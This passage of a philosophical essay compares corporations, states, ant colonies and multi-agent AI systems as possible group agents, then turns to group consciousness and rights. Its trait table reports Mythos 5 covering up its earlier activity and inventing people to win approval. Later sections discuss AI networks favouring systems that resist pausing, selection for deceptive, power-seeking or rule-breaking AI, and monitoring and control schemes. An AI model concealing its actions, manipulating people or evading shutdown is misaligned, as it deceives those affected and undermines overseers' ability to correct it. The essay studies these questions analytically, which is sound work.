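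Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team that anyone could join over the internet and that voted on its moves. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Kasparov could read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. Nielsen (2007) recalls in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov still called the game the greatest in the history of chess. The team may well have played better than any of its members would have alone.

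The limit on speed is harder to dispute. Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours, and people can share 900 of those hours but have to do the other 100 one after another. With n equally good workers, and no time lost on coordination, the project takes

100 + 900/n hours

A hundred workers need 109 hours, and ten thousand still need slightly more than 100. A single AI system that worked ten times as fast as a person would also need 100 hours, and a hundred copies of it would need 10.9. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives another example: no number of people could play great chess at one second per move. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists could not have done Einstein's work on general relativity.

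AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* stresses the other side. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works there, but people can divide up that work. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. One reason may be that companies pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, as *The UFAI among us* observes. The ferry captains who asked for a warning light had the right information, but the company did not act on it.

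### People who can refuse

Yudkowsky also points out that companies depend on people who have interests of their own. Tobacco companies have treated the public very callously, but their staff would object to a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. Managers may also turn down a profitable plan because they could go to prison for it. For example, shareholders might gain if their company had a rival's chief executive killed, but the people who arranged the murder would bear most of the risk.

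In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, an event that opens the interview in Lewis and Runciman's *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023). Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. On French's account, the company had decided to dismiss Altman, because its board had the authority to do so. But the company depended on its staff to make that decision last.

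People often go along with harmful policies, so refusal is not a reliable safeguard. Tobacco companies have had little trouble finding staff to sell cigarettes, and most employers can replace someone who objects. Still, a company that wants to do something monstrous needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might warn the police or the press.

### Six traits compared

The table makes a more detailed comparison using Ngo's six traits of goal-directed agency. The AI agent is a language model that can use a computer and works through a task without a person directing each step. The agent's ratings rely partly on the cyber-security test of Mythos 5, which shows what such a system can do but not how it usually behaves.

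| Trait | Large firm | State | Ant colony | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | High: its forecasts cover its own finances and its effect on the market | High: its ministries track its own budget, forces and reputation | Low: nothing suggests that it represents itself as a colony | Medium: when challenged, Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Planning | High: designing an airliner takes years of coordinated steps | High: France worked toward an atomic bomb through several governments | Low: it responds to nests that its ants have already found | High: inventing people to win someone's approval takes several steps in the right order |
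| Consequentialism | Medium: boards compare expected profits, but managers also protect themselves | Medium: Kennedy's advisers weighed likely Soviet responses, but bargaining also shaped the decision | Low: better nests attract ants faster, without any forecast of results | Medium: it can choose steps for their results, but may also repeat habits from training |
| Scale | High: it invests for decades and in many countries | High: its debts and treaties last for generations | Low: its choices concern the area around the nest | Low: its choices mostly concern the current task |
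| Coherence | Medium: staff share policies, but departments compete | Varies: Poland's parliament could hardly decide anything, while other states control their officials well | High in choosing a nest, lower where members compete to breed | Medium: it can pursue one goal throughout a task, but its answers may change with the wording of a request |
| Flexibility | Medium: it can enter a new business, but routines persist | Medium: Soviet leaders changed course over Cuba, but their construction crews kept to routine | Medium: it adjusts how it chooses a nest, but handles few kinds of problem | High: it can change tactics and work on many kinds of problem |

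The high ratings for firms and states do not prove that they are agents. As Yudkowsky notes, a company can plan and think strategically largely because its members can, so an individualist could attribute these abilities to the directors. The colony's high rating for coherence is better evidence of a group-level property, since no single ant compares the nests.

Firms and states differ most from the AI agent in scale, which Ngo links to power-seeking. But the AI agent's low rating for scale could rise quickly if people gave it longer assignments. List imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody has defined in advance. Such a system would have to act on its own initiative, whereas many of today's systems wait for a request.

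A language model's coherence is also uncertain. Critics argue that a model has no stable beliefs if it gives different users conflicting answers. In reply, List argues that some of its internal states could still work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps a model predict text. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that tracked places and dates. This is evidence of stable representations, but a system could represent the world accurately without having lasting goals.

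### What carries over

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander replies to the writer Ted Chiang, who had suggested that technology billionaires fear a ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies. Alexander argues that this likeness can't show the fear to be groundless, just as the likeness between fusion power plants and stars doesn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Some readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang, whom they took to be warning about capitalism, not arguing that AI is safe. A general likeness settles little, and it is more useful to ask which particular features companies and AI share.

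One similarity is that an institution or an AI system can pursue something that nobody involved wants. A company can adopt a policy that all its members reject, and an AI system can do things that neither its makers nor its users asked for. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, whose staff know that people value time with their friends in person, but which has little incentive to act on this. An AI system could likewise understand what people value without making it a goal.

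Goals can also drift from a founding purpose. The founders of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, tried to protect its culture at some cost to shareholders, including eBay. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against them because, by choosing a for-profit company, they had taken on a duty to promote its value for stockholders. Kuipers thinks competition also pushes companies to accumulate wealth, since those that fail to do so tend not to survive. Bostrom's point about intermediate goals suggests that an AI system might likewise come to seek money or computer access.

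This drift has limits. Kuipers notes that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the company's long-term value. Companies don't always pursue survival well either. Stross reports that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500 index has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. Many of these companies merged with others, and their managers may have profited from the sale.

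Some methods of controlling firms and states can also be used on AI. TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024) argues that societies need to make their checks on governments and corporations relevant to AI. A developer can limit which files an AI agent may change, much as a company limits which contracts a manager may sign. It can also require a second approval for risky actions and keep records for auditors. Incentives are harder to apply to AI. A fine affects a company because it wants money and its managers want to keep their jobs, but it would not deter an AI system that wanted neither. The law can still punish whoever runs the system, provided they can be identified and are able to control the system.

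### What does not carry over

A company that opens a second office has to hire and train staff, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained system onto any suitable computer, and the copy starts with everything the original had learned. Kuipers points out that people can also create companies easily, and can split or merge them, but registering a new company doesn't give it experienced staff.

Companies and AI agents also get their goals in different ways. Founders write a company's purpose into its charter, and its staff can read it, argue about it and ask a court what it means. Engineers can give an AI agent written instructions, but what it does with them depends on its training. During training, engineers have the system attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Different goals can earn the same score. A customer-service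 agent that gets high ratings in training might have the goal of helping customers or of being rated highly. Its developers could tell the difference only when helping customers conflicts with pleasing them, such as when a customer wants to hear that a faulty product is safe.

Companies can do little to improve their own intelligence. They can train their staff and reorganise departments, but they can't redesign the brains that do most of their thinking. An AI system that was good at AI research might be able to design a better successor, which could then do the same. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (May 2026) compared this to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself, and predicted that such technology could exist within two years.

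Finally, an AI system can operate without human members. Nobody inside it can then resign or call the police, which is the safeguard Yudkowsky sees in companies. The people who supply its computers could still refuse to cooperate, but only if they knew what it was doing and could switch it off.

*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* simplifies the comparison by assuming that companies don't use AI. Real companies do, and Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers what would happen if they automated their management as well as their workers. Such a company could still have the legal right to own property and sign contracts, and could still need revenue, but it would run at the speed of software and have no staff who could threaten to leave.

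## When many AI systems make up one agent

A fully automated company would probably run on many AI systems. Some might write software, others might negotiate with suppliers, and one might decide what to work on next. If the company started breaking the law to make money, that goal might belong to one of the systems, to the person who owned them, or to the whole arrangement. If it belonged to the whole arrangement, developers who tested each system separately might find nothing wrong.

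### Cooperation, competition, copies and specialists

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that the six traits of goal-directed agency don't all have to be in the same neural network. A collective AGI, in which general ability belongs to many cooperating systems, could have them as a group. How goal-directed it would be depends partly on whether its members learned to cooperate or compete and whether they are copies of one system or specialists.

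If the members learned mainly to cooperate, the collective is more likely to be goal-directed, even if no member is very goal-directed alone. For example, one system might draft plans, a second might predict their results, and a third might carry out the best one. The group would then choose plans by their predicted results, although no member does all of this. It might still be inflexible, because the third system might be unable to rethink a plan when something changed.

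Ngo expects training to involve some competition too, which would make the group less coherent. Members that had learned to outdo each other might also seek influence for short-term advantage. Such a group could still be dangerous without a common goal. People took over most of the world without a plan, because over thousands of years many individuals each tried to extend their own influence a little.

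In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo explains why it can be hard to train AI systems to cooperate. A system that tries out a new skill may at first get in the others' way, which lowers the team's score, and training then teaches the system to stop trying. Ngo also thinks a collective AGI is likely to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, because its members' goals may conflict.

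Systems that never trained together would have to work out how to cooperate when they met. One could send another a copy of itself to inspect, which no human ally can do. But it couldn't show its sincerity by putting itself in physical danger, as people sometimes do.

If a collective consists only of copies of one system, Ngo expects them to understand each other well and largely share goals, so developers might predict the group's behaviour by studying the original. Studying individual members wouldn't work for a group of specialists, since the group could be much more goal-directed than any of them. But specialists are easier to separate. For example, a developer could use the system that drafts plans without connecting it to the one that spends money.

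Specialized AI systems need to coordinate with each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that group agency may easily emerge from this need. It leaves open how much identical language models gain from working as a group.

### General ability spread across a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of systems, none of which is an AGI. Suppose someone wants a financial analysis of a company. One system takes the request and has a second find news and official filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends, and the first turns the results into a report. If a network could combine skills this way for nearly every kind of intellectual task, it would have general ability that none of its members had.

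Part of the argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, which gives developers a reason to build many specialists. Common standards for communication would then let these systems find and hire each other. The network's general ability might grow gradually as it gains skills, or suddenly if someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks.

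Part of the case is now out of date. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so one system may become general before a network is needed to make up for what it can't do. The argument from cost still applies, because even a fully general model might be a wasteful way to extract figures from a filing.

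A patchwork AGI wouldn't necessarily be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways to organise one. The systems could form a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, such as a fully automated firm. Or they could trade in a market, where prices coordinate buyers and sellers who each pursue their own aims. The market itself wouldn't need any goals, just as a city's food supply doesn't.

Tomašev and colleagues would look for two signs of a patchwork AGI. The first is a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. The second is stable clusters of systems that exchange a lot of information. These are reasonable signs of collective ability, but a well-run market could show both.

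*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses emergent capabilities separately from emergent goals, and describes both discussions as speculative. A new capability might come from AI systems making up for each other's limits, for instance if one kept records for others that had no long-term memory. A new goal might be self-preservation, which could be useful to a group even if it was no use to any member.

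Evidence of such a goal would be easy to misread. Suppose a network gives most of its work to whichever systems finish on time, and systems that pause when people ask them to are often late. The network will come to rely on systems that don't pause, and people will find the network harder to stop. That would be dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the network had a goal of staying in operation. We would have better evidence of a goal if people found another way to stop the network and it changed its methods to prevent that too.

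### Dividing up the parts of agency

An agent's goals, knowledge, plans and actions can come from different sources. A patient in a coma may supply only the goals, through wishes written down years earlier, while a doctor supplies the rest. A driver chooses a destination, a navigation app plans the route, and the driver follows it.

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing the work of powerful AI among many systems, with people involved in the decisions. To build a factory, for example, people would describe the goal and the budget to several AI systems, which would propose different plans. Other systems would criticise and compare the plans, and people would help choose one. Further systems would each do a limited part of the work, with a deadline and a budget, while separate monitors checked the results. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that forms its plans internally,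 where people may be unable to read them, and carries them out itself.

Dividing the work this way doesn't have to make any of the systems less capable. Drexler's model specifies roles and how they relate, and a very powerful AI could fill any of them. The model protects people by requiring plans to be readable before they can be approved, and by having different systems write and carry out each plan.

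One reader objected that even if every part was well behaved, the whole might not be, because each part would do better with a larger budget. Another replied that users could give the same question to 10 or 20 independent systems and look for disagreements, though this would take 10 to 20 times as much computing. It would also work only if the systems didn't share faults, so 20 copies of one model would be a poor check on each other.

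Drexler's model shows that people can get an agent's results without building a single AI agent, but it doesn't rule out that the arrangement as a whole is an agent. In companies, too, different people propose plans, approve them, carry them out and audit the results, yet List counts companies as agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions can give a system much more agency than its members have, though they don't do so automatically.

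Whether the systems make up one agent depends largely on where their goals come from. If they stop once the factory is finished and wait for another request, the people making the requests account for most of what happens. But suppose the owners tell them to keep the factory profitable, and the systems respond to a new competitor by redesigning the product, replacing one of their own members and asking the bank for a loan. The group would then have something like Pettit's plan for making plans, and would be a candidate for group agency even if every member did only one narrow job.

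Drexler also described language models as having no goals of their own. Developers have since trained them to carry out long tasks as agents, so the system that writes a plan may have aims that affect what it proposes. This makes independent critics more important than they were in the original proposal.

### Copies compared with clones

Many copies of one AI model look like an ideal superorganism. They all start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, much as the cells of a body share the same genes. Honeybee workers are less closely related than a body's cells and have to police each other's egg-laying. If identical genes prevent conflict between cells, perhaps identical weights would make a million copies act as a single agent.

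However, natural selection and training reward different things. Suppose an AI copy can give up 1 point on its own task to gain another copy 3 points. Natural selection would favour the same sacrifice between clones under Hamilton's rule, since their relatedness is 1. AI copies with identical weights could learn either to help or not to help, depending on how engineers score them. If the engineers score each action only by its effect on the copy that took it, helping loses a point and training discourages it. If they score the team's total, helping gains 2 points and training encourages it.

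Instructions can also give copies of a model conflicting goals after training, even though the copies have the same weights. If a buyer and a seller each ask a copy to get the best price, the two copies will work against each other. They may still share traits, such as a tendency to be honest.

When many AI systems work together, it can be hard to say how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection, and also consults other companies' systems. Months later, the FBI arrives because one or more of the systems had connected to a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues would count each lasting unit with a coherent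 set of goals as one agent. A penalty can deter such a unit because it can take away something the unit needs for its goals.

### What selection would favour

Competition might eventually make copies of an AI system work together even if nobody trained them to. By 2023, AI safety researchers were warning that natural selection could shape AI, because models vary, developers base new models on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds. They expected selection to favour systems that deceive people and seek power, because a system that will break rules has more options. They also thought kin selection might lead AI systems to favour each other over people.

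*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* points out that AI systems have so far been selected for doing tasks well, not for surviving independently. Useful designs also spread between unrelated systems through publication, whereas bats could not copy birds' wings. This weakens the comparison with colonies, because if developers can take one feature from a successful model and leave the rest, selection may spread that feature without favouring the whole family of copies. Selection could still be harmful, since buyers might prefer systems that break rules without getting caught.

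More recent models of AI evolution differ on what gets copied. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts each running copy of an AI system as an individual, and copies that share the same inherited way of behaving as a lineage. A lineage grows when its copies earn money and attention that support more copies. In this model, copies normally choose their actions independently, and a lineage whose copies always act together is an extreme case. Copies still share some risks, such as a fault in their weights that could disable them all at once.

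In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users choose both an AI model and a general attitude for it, such as collective or selfish, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. Users copy the combination of weights and instructions, so the same model could become common as a cooperator in one population and as a cheat in another.

Arbel and colleagues describe how selection could produce coherent groups of AI systems without relying on shared weights. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, which would need a secure digital certificate to hold property or sign contracts. Its managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because any other system might spend the company's money on its own projects. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and computing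 power, so the survivors would tend to have coherent goals.

The managers' audits would work somewhat like policing in a honeybee colony. But a worker bee only has to recognise an egg that the queen didn't lay, whereas a manager would have to identify another AI system's actual goals, which researchers can't yet do reliably. A company's goals might also be coherent but bad. Arbel and colleagues think such a company would still respond to fines, as long as it expected breaking the law to cost more than it gained.

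### Testing whether a group acts as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. This is close to applying Dennett's intentional stance to the group. They also require the group's behaviour to change with its circumstances, to exclude trivial cases such as an "agent" that values every outcome equally.

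One of their examples is a common type of learning program made up of an "actor" and a "critic". The actor chooses whatever action the critic predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Suppose action A really earns 1 and action B earns 5, but the critic starts by predicting 4 for A and 2 for B:

1. The actor chooses A and earns 1, so the critic lowers its prediction for A to 1.
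2. The actor now prefers B, because 2 is more than 1. It earns 5, and the critic raises its prediction for B to 5.
3. The actor keeps choosing B.

Neither the actor nor the critic had the goal of earning the most reward, but together they earned it, as we would predict by treating them as one agent with that goal. That prediction would have failed if the critic had started by predicting 0 for B and the program never tried actions at random, because the actor would then have stayed with A forever. So whether the pair acts as one reward-seeker depends on how its parts interact.

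Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked a different question about groups of language models: whether the group contains information that its members don't contain separately. In the experiment, ten AI agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't see each other's guesses, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, they overshoot. For example, if the total is 20 too low and each agent adds 5, it becomes 30 too high. The agents do better if some keep their numbers the same while others adjust.

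One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group predicts its own next result with how well the members predict it separately:

S = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each member now; group next)

Here I is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, except that their choices match in a round exactly when they matched in the round before. We can't predict from one agent's choice whether they will match in the next round, but we can if we know whether they match now. The score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit, all of it "synergy".

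If both agents always make the same choice and repeat it in the next round, either agent's current choice is enough to predict the next one, so the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Two perfectly coordinated copies therefore score worse than two agents whose choices predict nothing, which score 0. Because of this weakness, Riedl also used other measures and checked the results by shuffling the records to break the links between agents.

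Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, the agents got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a job, personality and values. In the third, the agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

The typical group showed some synergy in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual significance test, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The finding therefore depends on the combined evidence from many groups, which was very strong. Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and one agent justified its guess by its experience of herding cattle. The instruction to think about others increased these differences further. The guesses of any three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only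 in groups with that instruction, and three agents predicted it hardly any better than the best two.

Better coordination didn't clearly produce better results, as success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Groups did better when they had both synergy and "redundancy", meaning that the agents responded similarly to the shared feedback, but neither helped by itself. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly kept overshooting. Riedl didn't test whether a group could beat a single agent.

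*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use this kind of measure before they call a group of AI systems more than the sum of its parts. They should, but a group can have synergy without being an agent. The two agents choosing heads or tails had as much synergy as possible and no goal. Riedl, too, notes that such patterns arise in very simple systems, including models of contagion. The groups in the experiment did have a goal, but the experimenter gave it to them. To find out whether a group has made a goal its own, researchers would have to change its circumstances, for example by removing members or blocking its usual method, and see whether it still pursues the same result.

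### An order that binds its makers

In 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work alone developed roles and commitments among themselves. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) calls this "self-transcendence", in which individuals together create an order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. For example, a queue can form without anyone organizing it, but people who arrive later have to join at the back.

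Grinbaum gives several reasons to regard the agents' order as real. Nobody had designed a collective agent, yet the order's conventions and projects outlasted individual members, and different agents took on different roles. Some agents also said they accepted setbacks to their own tasks because of their commitments to others. Grinbaum acknowledges that the reasons a language model writes down may not cause its behaviour. But an account of only the agents' original tasks would still leave out much of what influenced them.

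Even so, Grinbaum concludes that this was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The order had no clear boundary, its membership kept changing, and it had no single procedure for making decisions. Nobody could hold it responsible as a body. Some agents became prominent coordinators, but none controlled the whole, and when some disappeared, their work continued. Of the four answers to who acts when an institution acts, neither "the leaders" nor "the institution itself" fits this case well.

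Copying may explain some of this order. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied the conventions of thousands of AI agents and found that an agent adopts an option with a probability close to that option's share of the examples it can see. If 70% of the visible examples follow one convention, a newcomer has roughly a 70% chance of following it too. Conventions can spread this way without any group goal, much as ants in a large team pull whichever way the load is already moving. But the study looked at choices such as names and wording. Copying less easily explains why an agent would keep a promise it would gain by breaking, although the agent may have learned from human writing that people are supposed to keep their promises.

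Grinbaum also warns about how people retell such events. In an ancient Jewish story, two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to commit a forbidden act together, because their leader fears being punished alone. The oath turns many individuals into one group at a single moment. Grinbaum found no such moment in the records of the AI agents, but news reports soon described a "swarm" and a "hive mind". A story with one culprit is easier to follow, but it can draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the systems.

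A group agent doesn't need a founding moment like the one in Hobbes's account, where a crowd becomes one person by authorising a representative. If AI agents gradually developed a procedure for choosing between projects, and newcomers followed it even when their own tasks favoured a different project, they would meet Pettit's main condition for group agency without ever having agreed to form a group.

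## Whether a group agent has a mind or moral status

Even if a company is an agent, it may not feel anything. But people often treat agency and experience as one question, as Velasquez did in arguing that companies have no real intentions. Someone could make the opposite mistake and conclude that a company must have an inner life because it has goals.

The question is hard partly because "conscious" has two meanings. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) separates awareness from experience. A system is aware of something if it can use information about it in what it says and does. In this sense, the FBI can be aware of a clue, and a university closed for the holidays counts as asleep until a scandal makes it respond. Experience is what it feels like to be in a state, such as tasting a lemon or having a headache.

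List thinks groups literally have awareness, because he takes awareness to depend only on how a system uses information. Whether groups have experiences is disputed. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people are much more willing to say a group intends something than that it feels something. A later study suggested that this reluctance depends partly on culture, so it isn't strong evidence about groups themselves.

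### Could the United States be conscious?

Materialists think that conscious beings consist entirely of matter and are conscious because of how that matter is organised. Wendt concluded that a state can't be conscious if everything is physical. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues for nearly the opposite. The argument has five steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
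2. Aliens that talked and behaved much as people do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some of these aliens might have bodies with gaps between the parts, or consist of many smaller animals. So neither feature rules out consciousness.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, a conscious being needn't be very clever. A scattered being no cleverer than a rabbit could therefore be conscious.
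5. The United States is a scattered being with the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious, and it has them to at least the same degree as a rabbit.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can send their tentacles off to hunt separately and still think as one animal. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects in their heads and humps. They learn our languages, join our companies and enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who Shakespeare was. Schwitzgebel thinks only prejudice could make us deny that such creatures are conscious.

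For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares the amount of information in a human brain and in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. Much of what they see is the work of other people. If 1/300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as communication between people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

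Transferring a lot of information can't be enough for consciousness, since a large download isn't conscious. But the United States also uses information to pursue goals and monitor itself. It fights wars, watches for asteroids, counts its population and announces its position on other countries' weapons programmes.

The numerical comparison is loose, because most of what Americans see never affects anything their country does. Schwitzgebel answers that much of the information neurons exchange has no wider effect either.

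### What it costs to say no

Anyone who rejects the conclusion but remains a materialist has to say what the United States lacks. Schwitzgebel thinks that each of the obvious answers has a cost:

| Reason to deny that the United States is conscious | Cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody is conscious | We would have to deny our own experience |
| Consciousness requires language | Dogs and human babies would feel nothing, and the United States makes official statements anyway |
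| Consciousness requires neurons packed into a brain | Aliens who wrote about their feelings would have none, merely because of their biology |
| Consciousness requires fast, synchronised signals, as the philosopher Andy Clark has argued for human brains | Intelligent aliens who thought slowly, or one step at a time, would feel nothing |
| A conscious being's representations can't depend on other minds, as Fred Dretske suggested | Antheads with conscious insects would feel nothing, however they behaved |
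| A conscious being's abilities must come mainly from how its parts interact, as David Chalmers suggested without endorsing the idea | A rabbit may owe its ability to spot a snake mainly to one specialised part of its brain |

Chalmers's suggestion seems the most promising. When the State Department announces a position on Iran, the officials who write the statement understand it, so much of the intelligence in American policy may come from individual Americans. An anthead's intelligence must come from how its insects interact, because no insect understands what the anthead says about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel replies that Americans exchange so much information that their interactions probably matter too, but nobody has measured how much.

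Another response is that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam adopted a rule like this for pain in 1965, to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature. Ned Block objected with another thought experiment, in which tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each take over the work of one neuron. You would act as before and still insist that you were conscious, but Putnam's rule implies that you would feel nothing.

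Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defended another principle by which the country is not conscious. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the principle might not exclude real groups. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members that seem irrelevant.

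Schwitzgebel isn't sure that the United States is conscious. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he noted that the argument could instead be a reason to reject materialism, a challenge to find criteria that exclude countries, or a reason to distrust this kind of theorising.

### Measuring how much a group integrates

List accepts that states are agents but argues that they have little or no experience. The argument depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to global workspace theory, consciousness arises when a system collects information from its specialised parts and makes it available to all of them. A company with good internal communication might be conscious by this standard. But List thinks this theory explains awareness without explaining subjective experience.

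List relies instead on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. On this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another as a whole. The measure of this is Φ (phi), and List uses a simplified version:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix A's present state, set B's at random, and work out how uncertain A's next state is, in bits. This shows how much A depends on B.
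3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part. The total for that division is Φ.

Some simple systems of on-off switches show how this works:

| System | Weakest division | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Two switches that each reverse their own state | Between the switches | 0 bits |
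| Two switches that each copy the other | Between the switches | 2 bits |
| Four switches, in two pairs that copy each other | Between the pairs | 0 bits |
| A ring of 1,000 switches that each copy the one on their left | Into two halves of the ring | 2 bits |

A thousand switches can therefore score no higher than two. If the theory is right, the 10¹⁴ connections Schwitzgebel counts don't show that the United States is conscious, because Φ depends on how the connections are arranged.

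Brain research gives the theory some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its parts appear to be less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, it sets off a widespread and varied response. In unconscious people, the response stays local or follows a simple, uniform pattern.

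List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in companies and states:

- Their departments are fairly self-contained, somewhat like the separate pairs of switches.
- Even a central body such as a board would keep much of its order if some of its members began to act at random.
- Most of the information processing happens inside individual members.

The second reason is doubtful because the other directors might remain orderly but think quite different things depending on what their erratic colleagues said, which is a form of dependence that Φ measures. The third is stronger. We can divide a company into two groups of people, without cutting through anyone's brain, and the groups then affect each other only through things like speech and writing. That is probably very little compared with what passes between the parts of one cortex.

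Nobody can calculate Φ for a real company, since that would require a complete map of how its parts affect one another. The theory is also controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a possible system that would have a very high Φ while doing only a mechanical calculation. List replies that the argument about groups requires only that a high Φ be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, thinks List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. List allows that a science-fiction group might, but doubts that any existing company or state does.

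### Why conscious members might rule out a conscious group

Integrated information theory also has an exclusion rule. When one system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. The whole brain has some integration, for example, but the cortex has more, so according to the theory a person's consciousness is in the cortex. In a company, Φ is presumably highest in the members' brains. The company would then not be conscious, even if its own Φ were considerable.

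Schwitzgebel objects that the exclusion rule could also work in reverse. If an election had so many connected ballot questions that the electorate became more integrated than any voter's brain, all the voters would lose consciousness, although they would go on behaving normally, and a single postal vote could be enough to cause this.

Tononi defends the exclusion rule partly by saying it would be absurd for two people in conversation to create a further conscious being. But the theory attributes a tiny amount of consciousness even to a simple light sensor, so it is odd to reject group consciousness for being strange. List's argument doesn't need the rule, since a low Φ would be enough to give a company less experience than a mouse.

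### Rights for the sake of people

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. List proposes that only beings with experience, or the potential for it, can have this status. A company or state would then have none, however well it planned or kept its promises.

A group agent that doesn't matter for its own sake could still have rights. List distinguishes rights that protect someone who matters for their own sake from rights that are justified by their benefits to others. A university needs to own buildings and employ staff to do its work, so society has good reason to give it those rights. An oil company should be able to sign contracts and be held responsible for its spills, but it isn't entitled to the rights of a human being.

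This affects disputes such as *Citizens United*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that free-speech rights protect corporate spending on elections. On List's view, a corporation can't claim such a right simply because it is an agent with opinions; whether it should have the right depends on whether the right is good for people. His view doesn't settle the case, since a defender of the ruling could argue that voters benefit from hearing what corporations have to say.

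List developed this position partly in reply to critics of *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with Pettit. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, objected to parts of the book's case for limited group rights. The main criticism, as List describes it, is that if groups and people are agents in the same sense, it is hard to see why they should have unequal rights. The book had simply assumed that groups lack whatever makes human beings especially valuable. It also argued that since individuals create groups, individuals' reasoning should settle what rights groups have. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, objects that parents create children too, but aren't entitled to decide alone what rights children have.

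List can give a better answer by appealing to consciousness. The case for unequal rights then depends on the claim that companies feel nothing, but one can accept that claim without accepting integrated information theory.

### If experience isn't required

In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, Vaidya (2025) argues that something can matter morally without feeling anything, as long as it has intelligence tied to preferences. Corporations have both, so on this view they have moral standing. A company's preference for staying in business would then matter morally even if nobody benefited from its survival.

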